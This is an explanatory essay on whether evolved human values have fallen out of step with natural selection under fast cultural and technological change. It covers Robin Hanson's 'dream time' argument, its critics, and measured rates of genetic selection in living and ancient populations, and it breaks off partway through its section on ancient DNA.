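# Do cultural and technological change outpace evolved human values, and would slower change bring them back into line?

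## What does it mean for values to fall out of step with selection?

Natural selection shaped human motives over thousands of generations, in surroundings that mostly changed slowly. People now act on those motives in surroundings that can change within a lifetime. Researchers examine the results in evolutionary psychology, evolutionary medicine, demography and cultural evolution, the study of how customs and beliefs change as people copy one another. Much of this work concerns whether people's values still lead them to do what selection would favour. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that the gap between the two is now unusually wide, and his critics have replied. The debate uses a few terms in exact senses, some of which differ from their everyday meanings.

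### Fitness and adaptation

An organism's fitness is its expected contribution of descendants to later generations, relative to others in the same population. A child killed by lightning leaves no descendants because of bad luck, not low fitness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Fitness* compares the idea to fragility. An organism can have a strong tendency to leave offspring and still leave none, just as a fragile glass may never break. If fitness meant the actual number of offspring, "the fittest leave the most offspring" would be true by definition and would explain nothing.

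Nor is fitness a count of children. A bird that hatches too many chicks may lose them all, where the same food would have kept a smaller brood alive. Steadiness counts too. In an example that the encyclopedia takes from the philosopher Robert Brandon, one organism leaves 2 offspring every time, while another alternates between 1 and 3. Both average 2. After ten generations the first has 2 to the power 10, or 1,024 descendants (the entry prints 512, which is one doubling short), and the second has 3 to the power 5, or 243. Growth multiplies, so a lean generation shrinks every generation after it. Pence and Ramsey, whose definition the entry calls promising, therefore measure fitness as a long-run rate of growth. In simplified notation:

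F = exp( limit, as t grows, of (1/t) × the expected value of ln N(t) )

Here N(t) is the number of descendants alive after t generations. The formula gives 2 for the steady organism and about 1.73, the square root of 3, for the erratic one. So a small family is not by itself proof of low fitness, because fitness also depends on how the children and grandchildren fare.

Behaviour is adaptive if it raises fitness in the environment a person actually lives in, and maladaptive if it lowers it. An adaptation is defined by its past. As the anthropologist Donald Symons (1990) insisted in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, a trait is an adaptation if it exists because its effects helped ancestors who had it outreproduce those who lacked it. The human taste for sugar is an adaptation whether or not it helps anyone now. Selection pressure is the strength with which differences in a trait lead to differences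 in survival, reproduction or copying. A population can change quickly under strong pressure, but if the pressure is weak, a trait may persist long after it has stopped raising fitness.

### Why selection did not build a wish for descendants

Most people do not want descendants above everything else, even though selection favors traits that lead to more descendants. The usual explanation starts from the fact that selection has no foresight. A person's genes are fixed at conception, and selection shaped them without regard to the world that person would grow up in. It could keep only what had already worked, which depended on cues that ancestors could detect. Symons gives the example of sexual attraction to youth. Nobody perceives age directly, so selection could tune attraction only to visible features that reliably went with age.

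A general wish for descendants would have guided our ancestors less well than motives with more immediate objects, such as eating what is sweet, keeping warm and protecting the baby. An ancestor with the general wish would still have had to work out which foods, mates and risks would lead to more descendants, and the results would have come generations too late to learn from. The more immediate motives didn't require that calculation. An evolved heuristic is a motive or rule of thumb of this kind, which selection kept because it raised fitness in past environments.

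The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides call creatures built this way adaptation executors, as opposed to fitness maximisers. *The Past Explains the Present* (1990) illustrates the difference with the Israeli kibbutzim, collective settlements that raised unrelated children together in small groups from infancy. As adults, these children showed little sexual interest in one another. The likely cause is a heuristic against incest, which dampens desire towards anyone with whom a person shared the first years of life. Those companions were mostly kin among foragers, but the heuristic also operated in the kibbutz, where they were eligible partners. Tooby and Cosmides think that the avoidance need not have any reproductive advantage today, and that whether it does is irrelevant to explaining it. A researcher who assumes that people maximise fitness would instead look for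 a hidden advantage.

Not everyone in the field accepted this. Some behavioural ecologists held that human behaviour, being flexible, still tracks fitness fairly closely in whatever setting people find themselves. Symons answers with fieldwork that Bailey published in 1985 on the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, to whom tobacco and cannabis were recent arrivals. About half the men and a third of the women smoked, with severe effects on their health. Bailey had known Efe to walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two hours and walk back, for a supply that would last twelve hours. The men who smoked had fewer possessions, and men with fewer possessions were less likely to obtain wives. It is hard to see this as fitness-seeking. (It is also indirect evidence, since it connects smoking with poverty and poverty with poorer marriage prospects, and stops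 short of counting descendants.)

Executing rules can be described as an organism's way of pursuing fitness, much as a chess program pursues checkmate by executing instructions. In a stable environment, this description predicts the same behaviour as saying that the organism only executes rules, so the choice between them matters little. The predictions differ when the environment changes. A maximiser would adjust to any change that affected its descendants, whereas an executor adjusts only to changes that its heuristics can register.

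### Mismatch in two cases

Mismatch occurs when a heuristic that was adaptive in a past environment is maladaptive in the present one. The textbook example is the taste for sweetness. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition*, a 2026 paper, describes it as a rule that sweet food should be eaten at once. The rule was sound when food was scarce, sweetness indicated something rich in calories such as ripe fruit, and the fruit might soon be gone. Now that sugar is cheap and plentiful, following the rule damages health. The damage to fitness is less certain than the example's popularity suggests, because diabetes and heart disease mostly strike after people have had their children.

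Sexual desire alongside contraception is a more telling case. For most of human history, desire led to children whether or not people wanted them, so reproduction did not depend on selection also producing an equally strong desire for parenthood. Reliable contraception lets people satisfy sexual desire while preventing most conceptions. *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis* (Longman and Shaw, 2025) reviews findings that hint at this effect. Muscular men tend to have more sexual partners, but the review reports a link between muscularity and number of offspring only for societies without widespread contraception. Fewer conceptions do not necessarily mean lower fitness, because parents who delay or space their births may raise children who do better. Judging whether low fertility is maladaptive at the scale of whole countries requires evidence about the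 demographic transition, the historical move from high to low death and birth rates.

Heuristics can go wrong at different points. *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* (Cofnas 2016) distinguishes traits that fail to develop, traits that develop but no longer have their effect, organisms that misread their surroundings, and organisms that read them correctly but respond in a way that no longer works. On this scheme, the kibbutz children misread their surroundings, since they responded to crèche-mates as if to siblings. A person who gorges on sweets has detected real calories but responds in an outdated way. Contraception leaves sexual desire intact but prevents the effect for which selection preserved it.

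### What a claim of mismatch has to show

It is easy to make up a story that traces a modern habit to an evolved heuristic that no longer suits its environment. A serious claim of this kind therefore needs evidence that the heuristic was beneficial in the past, that the relevant part of the environment has since changed, and that the heuristic now reduces fitness.

Medicine has gone furthest in testing such claims, with mixed results. Lea, Clark and colleagues (2023) set out three criteria in *Applying an evolutionary mismatch framework to understand disease susceptibility*: the condition must be more common or more severe in the new environment, it must be tied to a specific environmental change, and a bodily mechanism must connect the two. For heart disease, the evidence on the first two is strong. It is very rare among people who live by foraging, herding or small-scale farming. They get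 five to ten times as much daily physical activity as adults in industrial societies, and the few people in industrial societies who are equally active have similarly low rates. But Lea and colleagues find only a handful of clear cases at the level of genes. The best known involves variants of the APOL1 gene that are common in African populations because they protect against the parasites that cause sleeping sickness. The same variants raise the risk of kidney disease among African Americans.

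Kidney disease is a harm to health, however, and a claim that values have fallen out of step with selection requires evidence of reduced fitness, which is scarcer. Longman and Shaw argue that industrial surroundings may be lowering human fitness, citing, among other evidence, a study in which highly stressed women had conception rates 29% lower. But they infer the loss from how well bodies function, without counting descendants, and they present the idea as a hypothesis still to be tested. Cofnas, by contrast, points out that new technology and forms of social organisation have allowed the species to multiply enormously.

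Neither observation settles much, because fitness is relative. If city life lowered everyone's fertility by the same amount, the decline would not select for or against any trait. The relevant comparison is between people in the same environment who differ in the trait, but even that can mislead. Symons gives the example of fever. If fever fights infection, the people with the highest fevers may still have the fewest children because they were the sickest to begin with, so someone who compared family sizes would wrongly conclude that fever was harmful.

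### Does anyone know what the past was like?

The standard objection is to the first of these requirements. Human ancestors lived in woodland, grassland, desert, high mountains, rainforest and the Arctic, and researchers cannot observe how they lived. Paul Turke, who defended the study of present-day adaptiveness, complained that talk of an ancestral environment made the past into a "featureless monolith", and that researchers know too little about the past to base explanations on it.

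Tooby and Cosmides reply that they use "ancestral environment" to mean a statistical composite rather than a place or a period. It consists of all the conditions that bore on a given adaptation, weighted by how often ancestors met them and how much they affected fitness. The composite includes variation, so temperature, for instance, enters it as an average and a spread. It also differs from one adaptation to another, and the relevant past is much longer for the eye than for language. To the objection that we know too little about the past, they reply that the design of living organisms records the conditions that shaped it. Symons similarly argues that calling an environment novel means only that at least one feature to which the species is adapted now lies outside its historic range. We can know that foragers did not have large amounts of refined sugar, for example, without a full inventory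 of Pleistocene conditions.

This seems right as a defence of the concept. It helps less with particular claims, because we can define an average without knowing what it was, and this problem is greater for values than for foods. Cofnas mentions a dispute over vegetarianism, which looks new because until recently everyone's ancestors ate meat, but also looks old because every society has dietary taboos. Judging such cases depends largely on identifying which feature has changed. In *Evolutionary Mismatch in Mating*, Goetz, Pillsworth and colleagues (2019) hold that temporary sexual relationships are not in themselves a mismatch, since people have probably always had them, but that the anonymity in which people can now conduct them may well be one. They also caution against treating today's foragers as a guide to the past, since many of them have shotguns, vaccines and paid work.

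### Selection, learning and drift

So far "selection" has meant selection on genes. Two other processes can adapt behaviour to an environment, and people who argue about whether humans can keep up with change often don't distinguish between them.

Genetic selection makes some gene variants more common because their carriers leave more descendants. Individual learning changes what one person does through trial and error, and what they learn is lost when they die unless somebody copies it. Cultural selection works on what people copy. Chudek, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2015), in *Cultural Evolution*, give the example of a young hunter who wants to know how long to make his arrows. He averages the lengths used by the three most successful hunters in his community. Arrow lengths vary, learners inherit them by imitation, and the lengths successful hunters use spread more than the rest. These three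 things are all that adaptive evolution requires. If every learner does this and some length is best for hunting, then under many conditions arrows will converge on that length, even though nobody understands aerodynamics and nobody's genes have changed.

The same three processes could act on the taste for sugar. A woman who finds that sweets make her ill might give them up within weeks. Her neighbours might see her thriving and copy her, until avoiding sweets becomes a custom. If a weaker sweet tooth were heritable and people who had it left more descendants, the taste itself would also fade, though this might take millennia. The three processes can also push in different directions. As Chudek and colleagues note, ideas pass between peers as well as from parent to child, so a custom can spread widely even if the people who adopt it leave fewer descendants than others.

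Change can also happen without selection. Suppose learners copied three hunters at random and made small errors. Arrow lengths would wander, sometimes up and sometimes down. This is random drift, which also happens to genes, because chance alone can make some variants more common. Now suppose learners admired long arrows for their looks. Lengths would rise steadily without bringing in more meat. After 100 steps of equal size, a random walk typically ends up about 10 steps from where it began, while a steady push ends up 100 steps away. So a clear trend is not evidence of either adaptation or random drift. Hanson's phrase "cultural drift" covers both random and steady change, so long as adaptive pressures are not guiding it.

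### "Maladaptive" as a description

To call a value maladaptive is to predict something about descendants. Whether anyone should want the values that selection favours is a separate, ethical question. Cofnas observes that the ways mice have evolved to escape from cats are useless in a place without cats, but that such a place is excellent for mice. Similarly, a method of having fewer children can protect the health of the woman who uses it. Place and Yan (2026), in *An evolutionary medicine perspective on the design of non-hormonal contraceptives for women*, note that hormonal contraceptives lower the risk of ovarian and endometrial cancer, though the pill may raise the risk of breast cancer. Longman and Shaw report substantial support for the view that selection favoured aggression in men, but few people would conclude that men should be aggressive.

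There are therefore two separate factual questions. The first is whether a gap has opened between what people's values lead them to do and what selection would favour in their current environment. The second is whether slower change would close it. Slower change gives selection more time, but this helps only if people differ in the relevant values, pass those differences on through genes or teaching, and leave more descendants or imitators as a result. If any of these conditions is missing, the gap would remain even if the environment stopped changing.

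## What is Robin Hanson's dream time argument?

In 2009 Hanson published *This is the Dream Time* on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He imagined how people in the very distant future would look back on the present, and guessed that they would have more in common with our hunting ancestors than with us. He thought they would be struck most by how much "consequential delusions" ruled our era, by which he means "wildly false beliefs and non-adaptive values that matter".

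The name comes from Aboriginal Australian religion. Hanson opens with a Wikipedia passage that describes the dreamtime as more real than reality and says that whatever happens in it establishes a society's values, symbols and laws. He thinks the name fits the present because people act on beliefs as loosely tied to reality as a dream, and because some of their choices, such as those about nuclear weapons or engineered diseases, could permanently change the options open to their descendants.

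### The argument in steps

Hanson's comparison of the three eras comes down to a few contrasts. (Subsistence level here means an income just high enough to keep a population from shrinking.)

| | Distant ancestors | People now | Distant descendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Near subsistence level | Far above it | Near subsistence level |
| Growth and discovery | Slow | Very fast | Slow |
| Contact between distant cultures | Rare | Constant | Rare |
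| Knowledge of the world | Poor | Good and growing | Nearly complete |
| Behaviour | Mostly adaptive | Often maladaptive | Mostly adaptive |

He does not set the argument out formally, but it can be reconstructed like this:

1. People have always held false beliefs, and have always had values whose effects on their descendants they did not understand.
2. Among distant ancestors, who were poor, scattered and used to slow change, these beliefs and values still led to mostly adaptive behaviour.
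3. People now are rich, closely connected and used to rapid change, and in these conditions the same habits of mind often lead to maladaptive behaviour.
4. Distant descendants will again be poor, scattered and used to slow change, so their behaviour will again be mostly adaptive.
5. Therefore the present is an exception, more maladaptive than the eras before and after it, and it will end.

Premise 4 depends on a forecast that fast-growing groups will eventually outgrow the economy and bring incomes back down, unless a strong central authority stops them. If the forecast is wrong, the dream time might never end, but premises 2 and 3 could still be true, and the present would still be more maladaptive than the past.

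The word "delusion" can be misleading, because a false belief need not be maladaptive. Hanson himself says that our ancestors had many misconceptions that did them little harm. Some may even have helped them, since people who overrate their own abilities may persuade others to rate them highly too. So a return to adaptive behaviour would not by itself make anyone clear-headed. Hanson expects our descendants to be clear-headed for separate reasons. He thinks they will know nearly everything worth knowing and will be able to inspect their own minds completely. Values have fallen out of step with selection if they are maladaptive, whether or not they rest on false beliefs.

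### Seven causes, and what each depends on

Hanson gives seven reasons why people today would be so deluded. He does not sort them, but each depends mainly on the speed of change, on wealth, or on the scale of modern society. The difference matters because change could slow while people stayed rich and closely connected.

Rapid change is behind two of them. When knowledge grows quickly and keeps transforming daily life, many people conclude that anything is possible, so no idea seems too foolish to consider. Rapid change also disrupts signalling, which is behaviour that shows other people one's qualities. Hanson thinks people mostly misunderstand their own signalling. They believe they pay for doctors to make a relative well, when they are largely showing that they care, and that they take up politics to help the country, when they are displaying character and loyalty. This self-deception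 did our ancestors little harm because the displays suited their circumstances. But when circumstances change, people who do not know what a habit is for will struggle to adjust it.

Two more causes depend on wealth. Rich people can act on crazy beliefs and still live long, happy lives, because their money protects them from the consequences. They also signal more, which Hanson explains by what our ancestors could store. Few physical goods lasted long enough to save for bad times, but allies and reputations did. Selection therefore favoured people who responded to plenty by putting more effort into leisure, medicine, charity, morals and patriotism. By ancestral standards the whole modern era is a time of plenty, so people keep up the extra signalling.

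The remaining three depend mostly on scale. People think concretely about what is near and more abstractly about what is far away, a link psychologists have studied as construal level theory. A larger world contains more that is far away. Hanson also claims that abstract thought evolved largely to make a good impression, which makes it tolerant of ideas that merely sound good. This evolutionary claim is more speculative.

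Hanson also points to super-stimuli, products that trigger an evolved response more strongly than anything in the environment where the response evolved. His examples are drugs and the arts. Our ancestors occasionally heard stories and music around a campfire, where it was safe to let their judgement lapse. People today spend much of the day with stories and music made by teams of specialists. Only a large economy can support so many specialists, and wealth lets people buy more of what they make. But the consumers need not be rich. The Efe foragers who walked for hours to get tobacco were poor, but a wider economy had brought it within reach.

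Professional persuaders work in a similar way. People respond to eloquence, drama and repetition as well as to logic, perhaps because doing so once helped our ancestors ally with high-status companions. People now hear arguments and stories from professionals who are far more skilled than anyone in a forager band. These professionals say what their audiences or patrons want to hear, whether or not it is true.

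On this sorting, slower change would directly weaken only two of the seven causes. It would also give selection more time to act on the other five, for example by favouring people who resist drugs. But wealth would still cushion people from their mistakes, so a mistake may reduce their number of descendants only slightly or not at all.

Hanson offers no measurements for any of the seven. The symptoms he lists are small families, purchases driven by advertising, medical spending that does not make people healthier, education that does not make them more productive, and a preference for democracy over rule by experts. Only small families bear directly on fitness. Useless medicine, for example, could make a whole country poorer without giving anyone more or fewer descendants than their neighbours.

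### Genes outrun by farming, culture by industry

Hanson put the point more sharply in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a future economy of ems (whole brain emulations), which are computer models of particular human brains. He argues that farming changed people's surroundings too fast for genetic selection to keep up, and that industry now changes them too fast even for cultural selection.

Hanson estimates that the forager population doubled about every 250,000 years and the farming population about every 1,000, while the industrial economy doubles about every 15. If a generation lasts 25 years, those doubling times are 10,000 generations, 40 generations and less than one. Economic growth is only a rough guide to how much the demands on people change, so we can't tell from these figures at what point selection fails to keep up.

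In Hanson's account, culture made up for slow genetic change during the farming era. Much of farm life, including open domination by superiors, organised war, and long, tedious work, could feel wrong to people with a forager's instincts. Pressure to conform and religions with moralising gods induced them to live that way anyway. If he is right, values can suit an environment for thousands of years even if genes lag behind, provided that culture adapts.

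Hanson thinks rich people have since moved back towards forager habits, with more leisure, more equality and looser sexual rules, partly because they have less reason to fear the dangers that once made farming norms persuasive. He makes an exception for work, where employees put up with more ranking and ordering about than most farmers would have accepted. If he is right, slower industrial change would not restore the old norms by itself, because people would still be rich enough to ignore them.

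The book also distinguishes biological from cultural maladaptation. In Hanson's sense, people are biologically maladaptive when they have far fewer descendants than they could. A culture is maladaptive when it does less than it could to spread itself through war, trade, teaching or conversion. Both standards are demanding. Behaviour can fall well short of the maximum and still be at least as adaptive as it was in the past, so Hanson also needs evidence about the past to show that the present is exceptional.

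### Was behaviour in the past mostly adaptive?

Hanson asserts in the 2009 essay, but does not show, that our ancestors' illusions rarely made them much worse off. In 2024 a commenter on Overcoming Bias objected that many poor, traditional societies had ruinous customs, citing cycles of distrust and murder among the Sawi of New Guinea and the Yoruba of Nigeria, and the killing of supposed witches in many parts of the world. The commenter also pointed out that "dream time", Hanson's name for modern delusion, comes from the beliefs of a very old society. The Yoruba are a doubtful example, since they had large towns and kingdoms long before colonial rule. Witch killing is a stronger one, because it is a deadly result of a false belief and has occurred in societies that were neither rich nor changing fast.

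The anthropologist Robert Edgerton gathered many such cases in his book *Sick Societies* (1992). In a later restatement, *Traditional Beliefs and Practices*, he attacks the assumption that a custom must be useful because it has lasted. Some still defend that assumption. Heather Heying and Bret Weinstein, quoted in Econlib's *Sermons from Evolutionary Biologists*, say we should presume that any expensive and long-lasting cultural trait is adaptive.

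Edgerton criticizes, for example, Clyde Kluckhohn and Dorothea Leighton's classic study of the Navaho. They acknowledged that belief in witches caused fear and violence and sometimes made innocent people suffer. But they concluded that it held Navaho society together, because it let people turn their anger on witches instead of relatives and kept the rich from gaining too much power. Edgerton replies that they never asked why the Navaho needed witches for this, when other societies had solved the same problems with less conflict.

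His most dramatic case is the Xhosa of southern Africa, who killed their cattle and stopped planting in the 1850s because prophets had promised a new age. Mass starvation followed. This was clearly maladaptive, but it is a poor counterexample to Hanson because the Xhosa were living through the kind of upheaval he blames for delusion. They had recently fought a series of wars with the British, and a new disease was killing their herds.

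Edgerton's explanations are a bigger problem for the argument than that case is. He accepts that environmental change can make a custom maladaptive, but he thinks customs can be maladaptive for other reasons too. Soil erosion can be so gradual that nobody notices until it is too late. People lived with malaria for millennia before anyone traced it to mosquitoes. Leaders may be unwilling to give up privileges that harm everyone else, and most people will keep a custom that works just well enough, because trying something new is a risk. None of these reasons requires fast change, so if Edgerton is right, a society can change slowly for centuries and still keep maladaptive customs.

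Edgerton says it is "simply not known" how common such customs were in small societies, because few ethnographers considered the possibility. He also partly exempts economic practices, since a population that could not feed itself reasonably well would not survive. Hanson's weaker claim, that ancestral behaviour was "usually" adaptive, could therefore still be true.

Edgerton and Hanson also measure different things. Edgerton's *Sick Societies* treats widespread individual suffering as a malfunction of society, as Kirkus Reviews noted in 1992. Hanson's argument is about descendants, and a custom can make people wretched without reducing how many descendants they have. The Kirkus review also found circular reasoning in Edgerton's account of why societies collapse, and the anthropologist David Kertzer objected that many of Edgerton's examples were not typical of small societies.

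Joseph Henrich, who studies cultural evolution, gives a more general answer. According to Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?*, he thinks selection favoured people who trusted inherited practices over their own judgement, because a practice can work even when nobody who follows it knows how. So a custom whose followers have no good reason for it may be good or bad, although Edgerton counts the lack of a good reason against some customs.

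A dispute among commenters on another Overcoming Bias post shows how hard it is to settle particular cases. One commenter used Google's chatbot Gemini to check six claims from a review of *Sick Societies* and said that all six were false or failed to support Edgerton. Others distrusted the method, and commenters disagreed about what an article by the anthropologist Robert LeVine showed about one of the claims. A defender of the book observed that most of these societies have only one or two standard ethnographies and have since changed so much that the reports may be impossible to check.

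The reported customs also have competing explanations. Among the Maring of New Guinea, widows and other close relatives had to eat less during a long period of mourning. The critic thought this was adaptive because it kept women under control and patriarchal societies have many children. Edgerton's original complaint was that an ingenious person can defend almost any custom this way. Only a comparison of surviving descendants could show whether a custom was adaptive.

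Feuding raises a further difficulty, because a custom may help a group while harming its members, or the reverse. *When cooperation begets cooperation* describes raiding in small societies, where successful warriors gain status or goods while the whole group gains territory and deters its enemies. Among the Waorani of Ecuador, two men joined or provoked the great majority of raids, until enemies killed them in revenge. A Slate Star Codex passage on the New Guinea Highlands describes how groups that were better at raising pigs could obtain more wives and allies, grow faster and so fight more successfully. If every group in a valley feuds, all of them might be better off at peace, but a group that stopped fighting while the others continued could lose its land. Feuding would then be adaptive for each group even though it was terrible for everyone, because fitness is relative.

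Poverty puts some limit on how maladaptive a lasting custom can be. If a group that was only just replacing itself adopted a custom that reduced its number of surviving children by a tenth, it would shrink to about 35% of its original size after ten generations, unless it recruited outsiders. But this limit is loose, because where food supply keeps numbers down, each death leaves more food for the survivors, and the population may recover despite the custom.

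Edgerton's cases are therefore evidence against any claim that selection kept traditional behaviour close to ideal. Behaviour could still have been more adaptive on average than it is now, but Hanson has not shown that it was, because nobody has measured that average for the past or the present.

### What Hanson later thought he had missed

Hanson returned to the essay in a 2024 Overcoming Bias post, *Dreamtime Drift*. By then he believed that modern culture itself was drifting in maladaptive directions, and he asked how he had come so close to that view fifteen years earlier without reaching it.

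One answer was that the question of delusions had distracted him. He had seen that the world had lost much of its cultural variety and that selection pressure had weakened, but he had not noticed that cultures were also changing faster from within. In the 2009 essay, the main problem is that people's habits no longer suit a changing world. But if values are also changing, the gap could keep widening even if technology and incomes stood still.

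He also blamed the comparison of three eras, which had led him to treat the present as a single block and give little thought to how the effects might change during the dream time. And he had largely assumed that behaviour would become adaptive again, without considering how hard and painful it might be to raise selection pressures again. If wealth now shields people from the consequences of maladaptive values, restoring the pressure could mean making them poor.

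## Can genetic selection keep pace with change?

Hanson's claim that farming outran human genes is partly a claim about speed, and there is a simple formula for the speed of selection. Animal and plant breeders use it to predict how much a herd or a crop will change if they breed from chosen parents:

R = h² × S

S, the selection differential, is the trait's average among parents, counting each parent once per surviving child, minus its average across their whole generation. The heritability, h², is the share of the trait's variation that comes from genetic differences selection can act on. R, the response, is the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next.

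Suppose people with a weaker taste for sugar raise slightly more children, so that the average parent's taste is 0.1 standard deviations weaker than the average person's. (A standard deviation measures spread. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two-thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average.) If heritability is 0.2, children inherit a fifth of that difference, because the rest came from upbringing, habit and luck. The average taste then weakens by 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 standard deviations a generation. At that rate, a change of one standard deviation takes 50 generations, which is 1,250 years if a generation lasts 25 years and 1,400 if it lasts 28. The average person's taste for sugar would then be weaker than that of about five in six people today.

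By Hanson's figures, the industrial economy doubles more than once in each of those generations. However fast the economy grew, selection could still keep up if the best level of sweet tooth moved by less than 0.02 standard deviations a generation. But cheap sugar and reliable contraception each became common within a few lifetimes. In the roughly ten generations of rapid industrial growth, selection would have moved the average in the example by 0.2 standard deviations.

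The formula works well on farms, where the breeder decides who reproduces, but it is less reliable for people because a trait can go along with having more children without causing it. If healthy women both marry young and raise more children, selection will seem to favour early marriage even if marrying young has no effect on how many children they raise. In pre-industrial Finland, couples who had children more slowly had more grandchildren, but *Divergent selection on, but no genetic conflict over, female and male timing* suggests that the slower rate was probably not the cause. Couples who lost a child seem to have had the next one sooner, so a slow rate was partly a sign that children were surviving. Rapid births may also put children at greater risk.

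### Selection in living populations

The Framingham Heart Study has followed families from a Massachusetts town since 1948. In *Natural selection in a contemporary human population*, Byars, Ewbank and colleagues (2010) used its records to measure the strength of selection on several medical traits, estimated how much of the variation was genetic, and projected how the traits would change in later generations. According to Yale Alumni Magazine, the sample was 2,238 women, and the study predicted that in one generation women would have their first child about one month earlier and reach menopause about one month later. After ten generations, they would be about an inch shorter and two pounds heavier, and would have their first child five months earlier.

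Culture can produce much larger changes than these. Why Evolution Is True's *Are we still evolving?* (2010) points out that average height in Japan has risen by more than 11 cm since 1900 because of better food and medical care. That increase is over four times the size of the decrease predicted for Framingham, and it took fewer than half as many generations.

A ten-generation forecast also assumes that selection will keep acting in the same direction for 250 years or more, even as diets, medicine and family life change. The human environment is changing unusually fast, but the predicted rates of genetic change are not unusually slow for a species. Stephen Stearns, who led the Framingham work, told Medical News Today that they fall at the "medium-to-slow end" of the range for living things.

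The best evidence of a faster response comes from Île aux Coudres, an island in the St. Lawrence River in Quebec, where thirty families settled in the eighteenth century. Church registers recorded births, marriages and deaths, and most islanders married other islanders, so researchers could trace many generations of interrelated families. In *Evidence for evolution in response to natural selection in a contemporary human population*, Milot, Mayer and colleagues (2011) studied women who married between 1799 and 1940. Over those 140 years, the average age at first birth fell from about 26 to 22.

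Selection clearly favoured having a first child early. Other things being equal, a woman who had her first child about four years (one standard deviation) earlier had about half a standard deviation more children who lived to fifteen. To find out whether genes had changed, Milot and colleagues compared relatives of every degree and estimated each woman's breeding value, the part of the trait she could pass on genetically. They did this twice, because a long gap between births might mean either low fertility or time away from the island. With 572 women, including those with long gaps, heritability was 0.55 and the genetic part of the decline in age at first birth was almost three years. With the 363 women left after excluding families with such gaps, heritability was 0.30 and the genetic part was 1.7 years. Chance alone would produce a trend as strong as the first about 1% of the time, and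 one as strong as the second about 6% of the time.

Better food could also have brought first births forward, since well-fed girls mature sooner. Milot and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the trend, because better nutrition should also have improved child survival, which did not rise over the period. Sharing a childhood home had almost no effect on when sisters started families, which counts against a custom passed down within families. The case for genetic change is good, but it rests on one small island where conditions favoured it. Couples did not use birth control, so starting early led fairly directly to a large family. The change was also in the timing of births, which may depend more on when girls matured than on what they valued.

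Researchers now measure selection in much larger groups, including the UK Biobank, which holds genetic and health data on about half a million British volunteers. *Distinct genetic architecture in the tails of complex traits* describes a method used by Sanjak and colleagues in 2018. They divided each person's number of children by the average for people born at about the same time, then fitted a curve relating this ratio to the trait. If the curve slopes, selection is pushing the trait's average up or down. If it peaks in the middle, people near the average have the most children, and selection keeps the trait where it is.

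*Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* applies a similar method. Relative family size was 0.30 lower for each standard deviation of delay in first birth among women with only primary education, and 0.14 lower among women with university-level education. Milot and colleagues give an average heritability of 0.11 for age at first birth across several modern populations. With these numbers, the breeder's equation gives a change of 0.015 to 0.033 standard deviations per generation, close to the worked example.

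### Reading selection from genetic scores

Researchers can look for genetic change directly if they have DNA from enough people. A polygenic score adds up many genetic variants, each weighted by how strongly it is associated with a trait in a large survey. If the average score differs between people born in 1940 and people born in 1970, the population's genes may have changed.

*Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* reports scores for 33 traits in 409,629 people in the UK Biobank. Several average scores moved steadily over thirty years of births, by around 5% of a standard deviation. At that rate, a full standard deviation would take 600 years. Even this may overstate the effect of selection, because the volunteers are not a random sample of the population and emigration can shift an average without anyone having more children.

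A polygenic score is also a poor stand-in for the trait itself. Parents provide a home as well as genes, and a score built by comparing unrelated people mixes the effects of both. *Population phenomena inflate genetic associations of complex social traits* tests this in 1,095 families with DNA from both parents and a child. Children one standard deviation higher on the score for education did 0.34 standard deviations better at school at age 16. The advantage fell to 0.22 once the analysis accounted for the parents' scores. Part of the original association therefore came from the parents' circumstances, or from the tendency of similar people to marry, rather than from genes acting in the child.

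If a genetic score that predicts a trait this weakly shifts by 5% of a standard deviation in thirty years, the trait would shift by only about 1% of a standard deviation. Nobody could detect a change that small by observing how people behave. The true genetic change could be larger, because the score misses many of the variants that affect the trait.

### Ten thousand years of ancient DNA

Over longer periods, selection has changed people. The clearest case is lactase persistence, the ability to digest milk sugar as an adult. Most mammals stop making the enzyme lactase after weaning, and so do most people. The new custom of keeping dairy animals favored a genetic variant that keeps the enzyme in production. The variant became common in some populations that adopted the custom, in Europe within roughly the last 5,000 years. But even this change, which involved one gene and had a simple and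 useful effect, took thousands of years.

Until recently, ancient DNA had yielded only a few dozen such cases. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) reports hundreds, based on 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years. Migration is the main difficulty, because the arrival of farmers or herders can make a variant more common without selection. For each variant, the researchers therefore tested whether knowing when people lived improved the prediction of its frequency based on their relatedness to everyone else in the sample. Of 38 sites in the genome that earlier studies had reported, only 18 passed this test. Most of the others seem to reflect migration.

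Akbari and colleagues identified 479 places in the genome where they put the probability of selection above 99%. The typical strength of selection was a little under 1%. Selection of about that strength reduced a variant associated with straight hair and male baldness from about 50% to about 20% of copies in 7,000 years. Under stronger selection, the main genetic risk factor for coeliac disease rose from near zero to about 20% in 4,000 years, presumably because it protected people against some infection.

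They also tracked polygenic scores, and here too the movements were slow. The score for lighter skin rose by 1.8 standard deviations in ten thousand years, and the score for body fat fell by about one. The rates from the different studies can be set side by side by assuming generations of 28 years and a standard deviation of 6.5 cm for women's height:

| Population | What changes | Standard deviations per generation | Years per standard deviation |
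|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | Taste for sugar (invented) | 0.02 | 1,400 |
| Île aux Coudres | Genetic part of age at first birth | 0.09 to 0.14 | 200 to 310 |
| Framingham | Women's height (predicted) | 0.04 | 700 |
| Estonia | Women's age at first birth (predicted) | 0.015 to 0.033 | 850 to 1,800 |
| UK Biobank | Several polygenic scores | 0.05 | 600 |
| Ancient West Eurasia | Polygenic scores for twelve traits | 0.002 to 0.005 | 5,600 to 16,000 |

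The ancient rates are lower partly because they are averages over a very long time, during which selection often changed direction. A variant that raises the risk of tuberculosis became more common between about 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, reaching about 9% of copies of the gene, and has since fallen to about 3%. A study of either period alone would have found faster change than a study of both together.

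### What was selected?

The scores most relevant to behaviour are also the hardest to interpret. Akbari and colleagues found that variants now associated with higher intelligence test results, higher household income and more years of schooling became more common, mostly before about 2,000 years ago. The scores rose by 0.6 to 1.1 standard deviations over the ten thousand years.

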